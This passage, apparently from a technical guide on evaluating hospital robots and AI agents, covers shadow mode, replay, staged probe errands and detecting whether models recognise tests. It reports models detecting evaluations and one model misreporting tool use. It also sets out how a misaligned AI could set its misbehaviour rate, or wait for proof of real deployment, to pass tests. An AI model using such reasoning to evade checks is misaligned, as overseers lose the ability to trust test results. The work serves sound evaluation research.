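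Shadow mode exposes the new policy to real conditions as often as they occur in deployment, and nothing marks an errand as a test. It can also reveal faults that depend on live timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments on upgrades for embodied agents, isolated tests missed every case of a fault called retry instability, while shadow mode caught 8 cases per run. Those counts don't measure how often such faults would occur in a working fleet.

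The weakness is that the new policy's choices have no effect. If it would pass a parked bed on the left but the old policy passes on the right, the next camera image comes from the right. Suppose the old policy succeeds on 69% of errands. On 80% of errands, the new policy would have given the same commands throughout, and the old policy succeeded on 75% of those. The new policy would then have succeeded on at least 0.80 × 75% = 60% of all errands. Its results on the other 20% are unknown, so its success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The hospital can't tell whether the new policy is better than the old one, but it can restage the errands on which their commands differed.

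A language-model controller might also notice that it isn't in control, because it may remember telling the robot to go left when the robot went another way. The evaluator can prevent this by editing the controller's record after each step so that it shows the old policy's command instead of the controller's own.

### Replaying recorded work

The hospital can use recordings to run ten candidate policies on the same errands and to pick out every near-collision of the past year. But each recorded image shows where the old policy took the robot, even if a candidate policy would have taken it somewhere else.

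Tests that score a self-driving model's plans can hide how often it fails when it has to drive. The NAVSIM benchmark gives a model a recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, compared such plans with 269 turns in three simulators built from recordings of real drives, where the model's steering determined what it saw next. Four models made successful plans for 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM. In the simulators, they completed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

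Models struggle after small errors that recordings of human drivers don't contain. Inside a junction, 2% to 3% of one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path when it planned from recorded positions, compared with 12% when it had driven itself there. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, towards whichever side a model handled worse, made three models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. These figures don't give a failure rate for real roads, because results vary between simulators. One model completed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. But most of the turns were feasible, since replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of them.

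Replay results also depend on the scoring rule. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' published replay scores with their scores in simulated driving. Distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with driving performance across seven models. A NAVSIM score that penalises collisions and rewards progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight. Even so, a very cautious model came third in replay but fifth in driving, where it lost points for being slow. A ward robot that waits for the corridor to clear could likewise look safe in every recorded image but never reach its destination. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that replay can also penalise a good alternative to the recorded action. For example, passing a bed on the left may be just as safe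 as the route in the recording.

Recordings can also make the work look easier than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that logs leave out tasks that operators diverted elsewhere and requests that users never made because the old system was slow. If nurses carry urgent samples themselves, few urgent samples appear in the robots' records or in shadow mode.

More recordings from the old policy may not help. Suppose it sends 1% of errands through the lift lobby and the new policy would send 40%. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, measure the mismatch as

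mismatch = Σ d(k)² / q(k)

where d(k) is the share of the new policy's work that falls in situation k, and q(k) is that situation's share of the data. A perfect match scores 1. Here the mismatch is 0.6²/0.99 + 0.4²/0.01 ≈ 16.4. The upper limit on the mean squared error of the estimated performance is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of episodes. If the hospital has 1,000 recorded errands, another 50 from the old policy lower that limit by about 5%. Fifty test errands through the lobby cut the mismatch to 3.2 and the limit by about 81%. If the old policy never used the lobby, no number of its recordings would be enough.

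### Simulated deployment of language models

OpenAI has tried replay on a large scale with chat models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these counts with those from real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

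The simulated conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. A model asked to classify conversations labelled 5.4% of the real ones as tests, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. Two other measures were how often the model voiced suspicion of a test and how often it reasoned about being monitored. On all three measures, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

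When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

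To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any large difference from its real rate had to come from the replay software. The software explained most of the largest errors. A random sample of conversations can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million.

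Replay is harder when a model uses tools. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. When that model had the original records, the code files and examples of past responses, its simulations were hard to distinguish from real work. A model asked to pick the real version from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

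*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes DISH, a system that runs a coding model inside the program it would use at work, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages between the two so that a second model can control the scenario. The researchers showed each model a test record beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. With DISH, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 21% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.5 chose it 3% of the time, up from 0.1%. Gains for the other three models were not statistically significant, and the models voiced suspicion about as often as before, so real software apparently doesn't make an implausible scenario convincing.

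### What replay would need for cameras and motors

Neither study involved a robot. An evaluator can restart a conversation from its text, but video of a ward does not record everything that determines what happens next, such as the weight of a trolley or the grip of a wheel. Once the new policy departs from the recording, for example by turning left, the evaluator needs a simulator that draws the view from the new position and shows how people there would have reacted. The simulator also has to turn motor commands into movement, with realistic delays and slips, and return the readings that the joints and force sensors would have given.

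The nearest equivalent to DISH would be to run the robot's complete software on its own computer, with simulated sensor data in place of the real cameras and motors. Errors would have many chances to build up, because a two-minute errand at ten commands a second involves 1,200 commands, whereas Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation.

The hospital can run the same check by replaying the current policy on its own recorded errands. If the policy succeeded on 69% of those errands in reality but succeeds on 80% in replay, the reconstruction overestimates success by 11 percentage points even for the current policy.

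### Test errands in the ordinary queue

To see what a robot's actions lead to, the evaluator has to let it act. The evaluator can send a test request through the same system that nurses use, for instance asking the robot to take a packet of dummy tablets to a bed whose patient's name doesn't match the one on the packet. The request should come right after some ordinary errands, much as *SayDo* put harmless tasks before its hazards. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a similar method for language agents that replays real work and adds a test request at the end.

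Airports have long used this kind of test. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these probes from one European airport, which aimed to put them in 2.9% of images.

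The study compared officers' results on fictional threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, and a hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fictional threats. The probes could therefore help identify weaker officers, but they overstated how many real threats the officers would find.

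Poor realism may explain part of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 such images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. The evaluator designing a ward probe also has to consider who would plausibly make the request, where and when.

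Comparing individuals takes many probes. In Buser and colleagues' study, about 100 probes per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences between them. As the average hit rate rose above 90%, the number needed reached 189. At one probe per robot per day, the hospital would need over three months to give each robot 100. If all the robots run the same policy and their hardware is in similar condition, the hospital can pool their results and learn about the policy much sooner.

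Probes can also change the behaviour they measure. People are more likely to miss rare targets, so airports use fictional threats partly to make targets less rare. A robot that remembers earlier errands might become more vigilant in the same way, but one with a fixed policy and no such memory would not.

### Harmless stand-ins on the ward

For physical hazards, the evaluator can place an object such as a padded drip stand with no patient attached, or an empty gas cylinder beside a door. This tests both whether the robot's sensors detect the object and whether its policy avoids it. It can't show how the robot would respond to a child running out from behind a bed, unless somebody builds a realistic enough moving dummy.

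A stand-in has to resemble the hazard to every sensor the robot uses. A cardboard cut-out may look right on camera, but a depth sensor will show that it is flat. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed checking fictional threats by comparing officers' performance on them with their performance on real ones. The hospital can make the same kind of comparison in a closed corridor. If the robot keeps 88 cm from a real drip stand and 60 cm from the padded one, the padded one is not a fair substitute.

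### How many probes to use

If the hospital turns one errand in 200 into a probe, the fleet's 4,000 daily errands will include 20 probes, or 300 in 15 days. As with the physical trials, if the robots commit no unsafe act in 300 independent probes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe acts per probe is about 1%. That limit applies only to the kinds of hazard the probes imitated, in the proportions used, so 300 probes with drip stands would not show how the robots behave on wet floors.

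Suppose that real hazards of the same kinds occur once in 5,000 errands. The fleet then meets 0.8 of them a day alongside its 20 probes, so the share of hazards that are probes is

(1/200) / (1/200 + 1/5,000) ≈ 96%

This matters little if the robot can't tell probes from real hazards. Its actions depend on what it senses and remembers, so if those are the same in both cases, it will act unsafely at the same rate. For example, a robot that knocks over 3% of the padded stands will knock over about 3% of the real ones.

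The 96% matters a great deal if the robot treats harm in a probable test as unimportant. Suppose a controller assigns a penalty of 1 to a late delivery and 10 to knocking over a patient's drip stand. If it treated every stand as real, it would stop. If it assigned a 96% probability to a stand being a probe, the expected penalty for carrying on would be about 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so it would keep going, even when the stand was real. The probes would reveal this unsafe behaviour to the evaluator, but they would also have helped to cause it. The controller would stop again if there were fewer than nine probes for every real hazard, which means fewer than one probe per 556 errands.

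Using fewer probes makes the test slower:

| Probe rate | Probes a day | Days to reach 300 | Share of hazards that are probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 errands | 20 | 15 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 errands | 4 | 75 | 83% |
| 1 in 5,000 errands | 0.8 | 375 | 50% |

A controller might behave better because it expects a test. If it can't distinguish real hazards from staged ones, patients benefit as long as the probes continue, but it could behave worse if it learned they had stopped. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep running some probes for as long as it uses the robots. It should also keep the probe rate out of any document the controller can read. A simple navigation policy is unlikely to estimate such a rate, but a language-model controller could.

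Lowering the probe rate does not remove the recognition gap if the robot can pick out the probes.

### Keeping people safe

Probes should be harmless even if the robot does the worst thing possible. Dummy tablets should contain no active ingredient, and staff must be able to identify them, for instance by a mark inside the packet that the robot's cameras can't see. Someone should count every test object out and back in, because a patient who finds dummy tablets might take them instead of real ones.

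The robot also needs a stop that works independently of its policy and controller, such as a button that cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. Suppose the robot moves at 0.8 m/s, the observer takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. It then travels

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8² / (2 × 1) ≈ 0.9 m

before it stops. If the drip stand were real, the observer would have to press the button 0.9 m away, perhaps before it was clear whether the robot would steer around it. With a padded stand and nobody nearby, the observer can let the robot continue and see what it does.

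Staff can agree to the programme without knowing about each probe. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the officers knew that fictional threats were used to monitor their performance. The European Union requires extra training for officers whose hit rate is too low. The hospital should tell staff what it records and promise them that it will use the results to judge the robots, not the staff. It should get their agreement before the first probe and let them report problems or withdraw.

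Consent is harder to get from patients and visitors. The hospital can post notices about its robot tests, but a notice is not consent, so no probe should put patients or visitors in the robot's path, delay care or frighten them. The hospital therefore has to stage encounters with people elsewhere, with volunteers or dummies, rather than during normal operation.

Probes can also make staff complacent. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no projected threat is present. On the ward, a nurse who sees a robot heading for a drip stand might assume it is another test, and at one probe per 200 errands she would usually be right. The hospital should tell staff to treat every hazard as real, and should accept that they will interrupt some probes. The evaluator should record those interruptions instead of discarding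 them.

Finally, the hospital has to keep probe episodes out of the developer's training data. In a year at this rate, the fleet would meet 7,300 probes and about 290 real hazards, so a policy trained on its records could learn to recognise the padded stand rather than to avoid drip stands. The airport's hit rates rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the pictures. The hospital can keep a separate list of probes, remove those episodes before it shares any records, and regularly introduce new stand-ins. If an updated policy avoids 99% of the old stand-ins but only 90% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned to recognise the old ones. When a probe reveals a fault, the developer still needs examples to fix it, but these should come from new scenes with different objects.

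## Finding out whether the agent recognises a test

A padded drip stand is a valid test only if the robot behaves around it as it would around a real one. The hospital therefore needs to find out whether its robots detect signs of a test and whether this changes their behaviour.

### Four questions with different answers

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, whether or not it says so or acts on it. It raises four questions, and each needs a different method to answer.

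| Question | On the ward | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent tell a test from work? | Could the controller sort test errands from ordinary ones? | Ask it |
| Does it do so unprompted? | Does it notice during the errand? | Examine its internal activity |
| Does it say so? | Does its log mention a test? | Read its reasoning |
| Does its behaviour change? | Does it pass closer to people when there is no tape? | Run the same errand with and without signs of a test |

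Asking a model whether it was being tested and reading its reasoning for mentions of a test can show opposite trends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the newer model less aware.

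The change in behaviour matters most to the hospital. Vishwarupe and colleagues also put it first, because safety claims are about what a model does, and an outside auditor can measure that without access to the model's internals. The other three questions help the hospital explain a change in behaviour or suspect one it hasn't yet found.

### Believing it is a test and believing nothing is real

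Simulation awareness is a model's belief that its surroundings are not real and its actions have no real consequences. It often occurs together with evaluation awareness, but the two tend to distort test results in opposite directions. A controller that believes someone is judging its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test understates misconduct. If it believes the patients are fictional, it may take less care with them, and the test then overstates misconduct.

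In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated cybersecurity tasks for AISI to measure how often models recognised the simulation and how often they suspected a test of their conduct. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models did so in under 10%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the task, it identified such a test 45% of the time.

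Robot simulators may arouse less of this suspicion than one would expect. The models in *SayDo* rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. Details other than the graphics can reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports four that revealed a simulated habitat to the language-model agents running it: equipment readings of zero because nothing had run yet, timestamps that counted up from the start of the simulation, placeholder names for the crew, and a frozen clock. After these were corrected, the agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports, but the researchers caution that this does not guarantee that the agents took it to be real.

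### Asking the model

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes two ways to ask a model whether it recognises a test. The evaluator can show the model two records, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. Or the evaluator can load a single record as if the model had just been in that situation, and ask whether it was a test.

AISI used these questions to distinguish whether the task or the surroundings made a model suspect a test. It took records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a language model summarise the task in each one. It then ran the same tasks in its test software, where another model played the user and made up the results of commands. Since the tasks matched, models could recognise the test only from the surroundings. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the test, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5,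 was right 62% of the time.

When AISI ran its real tests, which gave models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, every model could tell them from ordinary use more easily than before, and the models often cited the high stakes of the task. More realistic software would not have done much to remove that clue. The test would still be a fair guide to behaviour in deployment if such tasks were equally common there, but the models it tested probably don't yet do them in deployment.

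The hospital could copy the design by restaging 100 ordinary errands from its records and showing the controller each restaged log beside the original. If the controller correctly picks out the restaged log 40 to 60% of the time, the staging is good. The hospital can then repeat the comparison with errands that contain a hazard. If the controller can pick out only those restaged logs, it is recognising them by their hazards, and more careful staging would not help.

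Asking the model about tests has a basic flaw. As *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out, the question itself introduces the idea of a test. The answer shows what the model can work out when prompted, but the model may not have considered a test at all during the errand.

### Reading the reasoning

Reading what the model wrote while it worked avoids this flaw. In AISI's tests, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. These counts include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

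A language model usually counts the statements in which an agent recognises a test, and it needs a careful definition of what to count. The judge in *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents whose duties conflict, looks for sentences that treat the situation as built for the agent. It ignores figurative uses of the word "test", suspicion that a colleague is testing the agent, and ordinary moral deliberation. Searching for the word "test" would not work for a hospital robot that carries blood tests, because the robot would use the word routinely.

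A low rate can also mean that the evaluator cannot see the reasoning. AISI recorded no mentions from GPT-5, but it had no access to that model's full reasoning. Many robot policies produce no text, so this method does not apply to them.

### Looking at internal activity

A model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. To look for this, researchers examine its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it reads and writes. Nguyen and colleagues built a simple detector, called a linear probe, for Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, and supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, v. If h(t) is the activation at the t-th of T words or word fragments in a new text, then

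score = (1/T) Σ h(t) · v

and a score on the "yes" side of a threshold counts as test-like.

Given a random test text and a random text from real use, the probe scored the test text as more test-like about 82% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. Prompt length alone gave 58%, so the probe was responding to more than length. It classed 81% to 100% of the prompts as test-like in three of four datasets for studying deception, and 37% in the fourth.

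These results show that the activations differ between the two kinds of text, but not that the model recognised a test, because the evaluator has no independent record of what it recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. How often the sign appeared depended on what the model was told about the prompt. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default, 94% when the instructions said that this was an evaluation, and none when they said it was not.

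The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the activations that came before it, using three kinds of detector that were given no information about its meaning. The best version of each had a median AUC of 0.66 for linear probes, 0.72 for a method that translates activations into likely words, and 0.63 for a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None is reliable enough to establish that a robot has not recognised a test. A detector's score can also easily be misleadingly high. In one benchmark, every prompt began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

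This result comes from a single model, which responded mainly to questions that looked like an exam. In tasks where the model had to use tools, the sign hardly ever appeared, even when the instructions announced an evaluation. A robot's work is closer to the tool-use tasks, so it isn't known how well such detectors would work on a robot controller.

Building in a known answer is still useful. The hospital could ask an engineer to program one robot to keep extra distance from people whenever it sees floor tape, and to hide it among the robots under test. If the evaluator's methods miss that robot, finding nothing in the others is only weak evidence that they don't recognise the test.

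### Changing the activations

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction like v to its activations or subtracting it. This might show how the model would behave if it mistook a test for real work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards "evaluation" made models mention tests more often. The size of the effect depended on the model, and strong steering produced empty or garbled output. Donnelly and colleagues could also move the section sign by steering, though a plain statement in the instructions moved it more.

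If steering a controller away from "evaluation" makes it refuse fewer dangerous instructions, the controller may have been refusing because it suspected a test, or the steering may have weakened refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the neurons whose activity changed most in sentences where a model mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at the level usual for other sentences. The share of answers that mentioned a test fell from between 13% and 52%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

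In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in answers that had never mentioned a test. The loss of the written suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. Removing the neurons' direct push towards refusal explained about half, since refusals recovered by about half when the researchers preserved that push and suppressed the rest of the neurons' effect. A steering experiment can therefore make a recognition gap look much larger than it is.

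Other evidence on whether suspecting a test changes behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing statements of test awareness had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

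Feng and colleagues also compared versions of another model, OLMo 3, saved after successive stages of training. The model mentioned tests about equally often after supervised training and after training on preferences, but substantially more often after RL on tasks with checkable answers. The comparison covers only one family of models responding to harmful requests, so it only hints that RL might have the same effect on robot controllers.

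### Running the same errand with and without cues

The hospital can measure the change in behaviour directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues write their Evaluation Differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the average outcome on a set of tasks with signs of a test and P_D is the average on the same tasks without them. With the ward's own mix of conditions, this is the recognition gap.

Suppose the hospital stages 200 errands with a padded drip stand in the way and runs each one twice. One run has tape on the floor and an observer with a tablet, and the other has neither. Everything else stays the same, including the robot, the load and the position of the stand, and a coin toss decides which run comes first. The results might be:

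| | Unsafe without cues | Safe without cues |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe with cues** | 10 | 4 |
| **Safe with cues** | 14 | 172 |

The robots act unsafely in 14 of the 200 runs with cues (7%) and 24 of the 200 without (12%), so the ED is −5 points. Only the 18 pairs with different outcomes carry information about the effect of the cues. If the cues made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to fall either way. An exact McNemar test works out how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4:

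p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 18 pairs can fall on the smaller side. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 9 points. Pairing narrowed this interval: the same two rates from 400 unrelated errands would have had a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the interval would have included zero.

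The hospital can still claim that the robots are able to steer around a drip stand, because the tests show this. But the 7% figure no longer describes their behaviour at work, where 40 such hazards a day would lead to about five unsafe acts instead of three. If the hospital had set a maximum of 10%, the robots would have passed with the cues and failed without them. If nobody can stage a convincing version of a hazard without signs of a test, Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave any claim about it undetermined.

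### Finding the physical cues

Evaluators cannot ask a navigation policy what it detected, so they have to work from a list of differences between tests and deployment.

| Cue | What the robot may sense | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | Tape or printed targets on the floor | Measure positions from walls and door frames |
| Lighting | Brighter or steadier light than usual | Use the ward's own lights at randomly drawn hours |
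| Staff | An observer who follows with a tablet | Watch through the ward's cameras, with someone dressed as usual near the stop button |
| Reset routine | The same starting spot, a full battery, one errand repeated | Start where the last errand ended and put ordinary errands in between |
| Preparation | A clean lens, freshly calibrated wheels | Take the robot from duty as it is |
| Data | Dummy names, a reset clock, errand numbers that start at 1 | Send the request through the ordinary queue |

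Some cues are easier to add to the robot's everyday work than to remove from tests. If tape like that used in a test lies in other corridors every day, the robot can no longer use it to recognise the test.

The list will probably be incomplete. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to sort records into tests and ordinary work without telling them which are which. It is encouraging if they can't, but a model may use features that people overlook. So the hospital can also train a classifier to tell the two apart from the robots' own sensor recordings, and try it on days not used in training. If the classifier succeeds, the evaluator can find out which features it relies on and add them to the list.

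The hospital should first compare errands that have all the cues with errands that have none, as the doping tests did with taped and untaped routes. If a gap appears, it can remove one cue at a time from the full set and repeat the comparison. A cue matters if removing it changes the result. However, removing cues one at a time can miss cues that duplicate each other. If a robot keeps its distance when it sees either tape or a tablet, removing only the tape will not change its behaviour, because the tablet is still there. Adding one cue at a time to an errand with none would reveal both cues, but it would miss a robot that responds only to tape and tablet together. Removing cues would catch that robot, so the evaluator needs to use both methods.

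Testing six cues in two directions takes 12 comparisons, and with 200 pairs of errands in each, the robots would run 4,800 errands. Each comparison would also need stronger evidence because there are so many of them. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be below about 0.004, so a split of 14 to 4 would not be enough.

Once the hospital knows which cues matter, it can look for a remedy. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* groups the options into making tests more like deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing awareness. Suppressing awareness may also suppress caution, which is the problem Feng and colleagues found, and removing the tape is simpler for a robot.

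### What a pass proves

Suppose the robots act unsafely in a share p of hazards that they do not recognise as tests, and never in those they do recognise. If they recognise a share r of the tests, the chance of passing n tests without a failure is

( 1 − (1 − r) · p )ⁿ

If p is 2% and the robots recognise none of the tests, they have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300, so a pass would be strong evidence that p is below 2%. If they recognise 90% of the tests, the chance rises to 55% and a pass is only weak evidence, because the hospital has in effect run 30 tests. The 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe behaviour after a pass then rises from about 1% to about 10%.

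The formula assumes that the robots' chance of recognising one test is independent of whether they recognise the others. If all 300 tests share one set-up, the robots may recognise all of them or none. If they have a 90% chance of recognising the set-up, their chance of passing is just over 90%. Varying the set-up therefore helps even if the new versions are no more realistic.

So far we have assumed that the robots' rate of unsafe behaviour is fixed. Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if an AI chooses its rate with the test in mind. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it catches no deliberate flaw in the code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it aims to plant flaws in real use. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to their figures.

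| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Flaws in use after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Chooses its rate but can't tell tests from use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | Up to 10,000 | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant gains nothing unless it passes, so it picks the p that maximises (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · p, which is 1/1,001. At a higher rate it would be caught too often, and at a lower rate it would miss too many chances to misbehave. Tests that the AI can't tell from use therefore catch most misaligned assistants and force the rest to misbehave rarely. For the hospital's fleet, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about four deliberate failures a day.

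These numbers depend heavily on the payoffs assumed for the AI. The 37% applies to an assistant that gets no value from doing its job properly. By the same formula, if an honest piece of work were worth more than about a thousandth as much to it as a planted flaw, its best rate would be zero. Kovařík and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and warn against reading its results as facts about real systems.

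### An agent that waits until it is sure

Real agents probably fall between the last two rows of the table, with occasional clues about whether they are in a test or doing real work. Kovařík and colleagues show that what testing can catch depends heavily on which of the two the clues reveal. If clues often reveal tests but never real work, a misaligned AI's best chance to misbehave is a situation without clues. It misbehaves there, and realistic tests can catch it. If clues sometimes reveal real work, the AI can pass any number of tests by behaving well whenever it is in doubt and misbehaving only when it has proof that the work is real.

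Deployment awareness is the ability to recognise real work as real, and some researchers consider it a greater danger than evaluation awareness. An agent that relies on it never has to spot a test. On the ward, proof might be a real fire alarm, with dozens of people leaving at once and smoke on several cameras. If a controller were certain that the situation was real in only 1% of the 40 hazards a day, it would still have about 146 opportunities a year. The measured ED from the paired errands would be zero, because removing the tape and the tablet does not add proof that the errand is real.

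One reply is that the evaluator can remove the agent's proof that it is in real use by making whatever provides that proof appear in tests too. If test tasks are mixed into the ordinary queue, the robots can't tell whether much of their daily work is a test. Kovařík and colleagues also mention limiting what the AI receives in use to what it could have received in a test. The hospital could, for example, keep the alarm system's messages out of the controller's input, if the robot can respond safely without them. This approach works least well for emergencies, which are hard to stage and have the most at stake.

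To behave this way, an agent needs a lasting aim that conflicts with the hospital's, and it has to plan across situations it has not yet met. A navigation policy that turns camera images into wheel speeds is a poor candidate. A language-model controller is a better one, although the argument rests on a model rather than on experiments with robots. Selection might produce similar behaviour without planning, as it did in the digital organisms that copied themselves slowly only when tested.

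Some people who accept the danger expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from use, or to read a hidden aim from a model's activations. Kovařík and colleagues answer that both hopes are guesses about future methods, and that an advanced AI might also learn to make its activations misleading. Today's detectors also perform poorly on the section sign, which is another reason for caution. Others think that testing will fail altogether for much more capable systems and meanwhile creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that far from conclusive.

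The most practical reply is that being certain an errand is real helps a misaligned agent only if it can misbehave on that errand and get away with it. If the hospital checks ordinary errands closely enough to notice misbehaviour, and takes a robot out of service when it finds any, the agent risks as much at work as in a test.

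## Comparing predictions with field records, and testing again

Checking ordinary errands also shows whether the earlier tests predicted the robots' behaviour accurately. Before release, the evaluator states how often they expect the robots to fail at work. After release, the hospital counts the actual failures and compares the failure rate with the prediction.

### Writing the prediction down

A checkable prediction includes a date, a software version, a definition of the event, a rate with its uncertainty, and the assumed mix of conditions. For the ward robots, the prediction might be that version 4.2 will make a wrong delivery on 1% of errands if 20% of items come in new packaging. A wrong delivery here means leaving an item anywhere except the requested bed or room. The ward's log has to use the same definition, or the comparison can show a gap between predicted and real behaviour that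 doesn't exist.

The hospital also has to measure exposure, which is the amount of work in which the event could have happened. It can use the number of errands for wrong deliveries and the distance travelled for collisions. Hours of operation can mislead, because a robot may spend half its shift waiting by a lift, where it has little chance of delivering anything to the wrong place.

Ando suggests modelling the number of human interventions in a way that allows for exposure. A standard form is

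log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b · x

where x is something measured at the start of a pilot, such as a readiness score, and a and b come from the data. Twice as many errands then give twice as many expected interventions. If b is close to zero, the score predicted nothing. Ando offers this as a test of his own readiness measures, which would have to change if robots that scored better did not need less help later.

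### Sixty failures where forty were expected

At a predicted rate of 1%, the fleet should make 40 wrong deliveries in a day's 4,000 errands. Suppose the log shows 60. If errands fail independently, the standard deviation of the count is

√(4,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 6.3

so 60 is more than three standard deviations too high. The exact chance of 60 or more is about 0.2%, which makes luck a poor explanation if the predicted rate was exact and the failures were independent.

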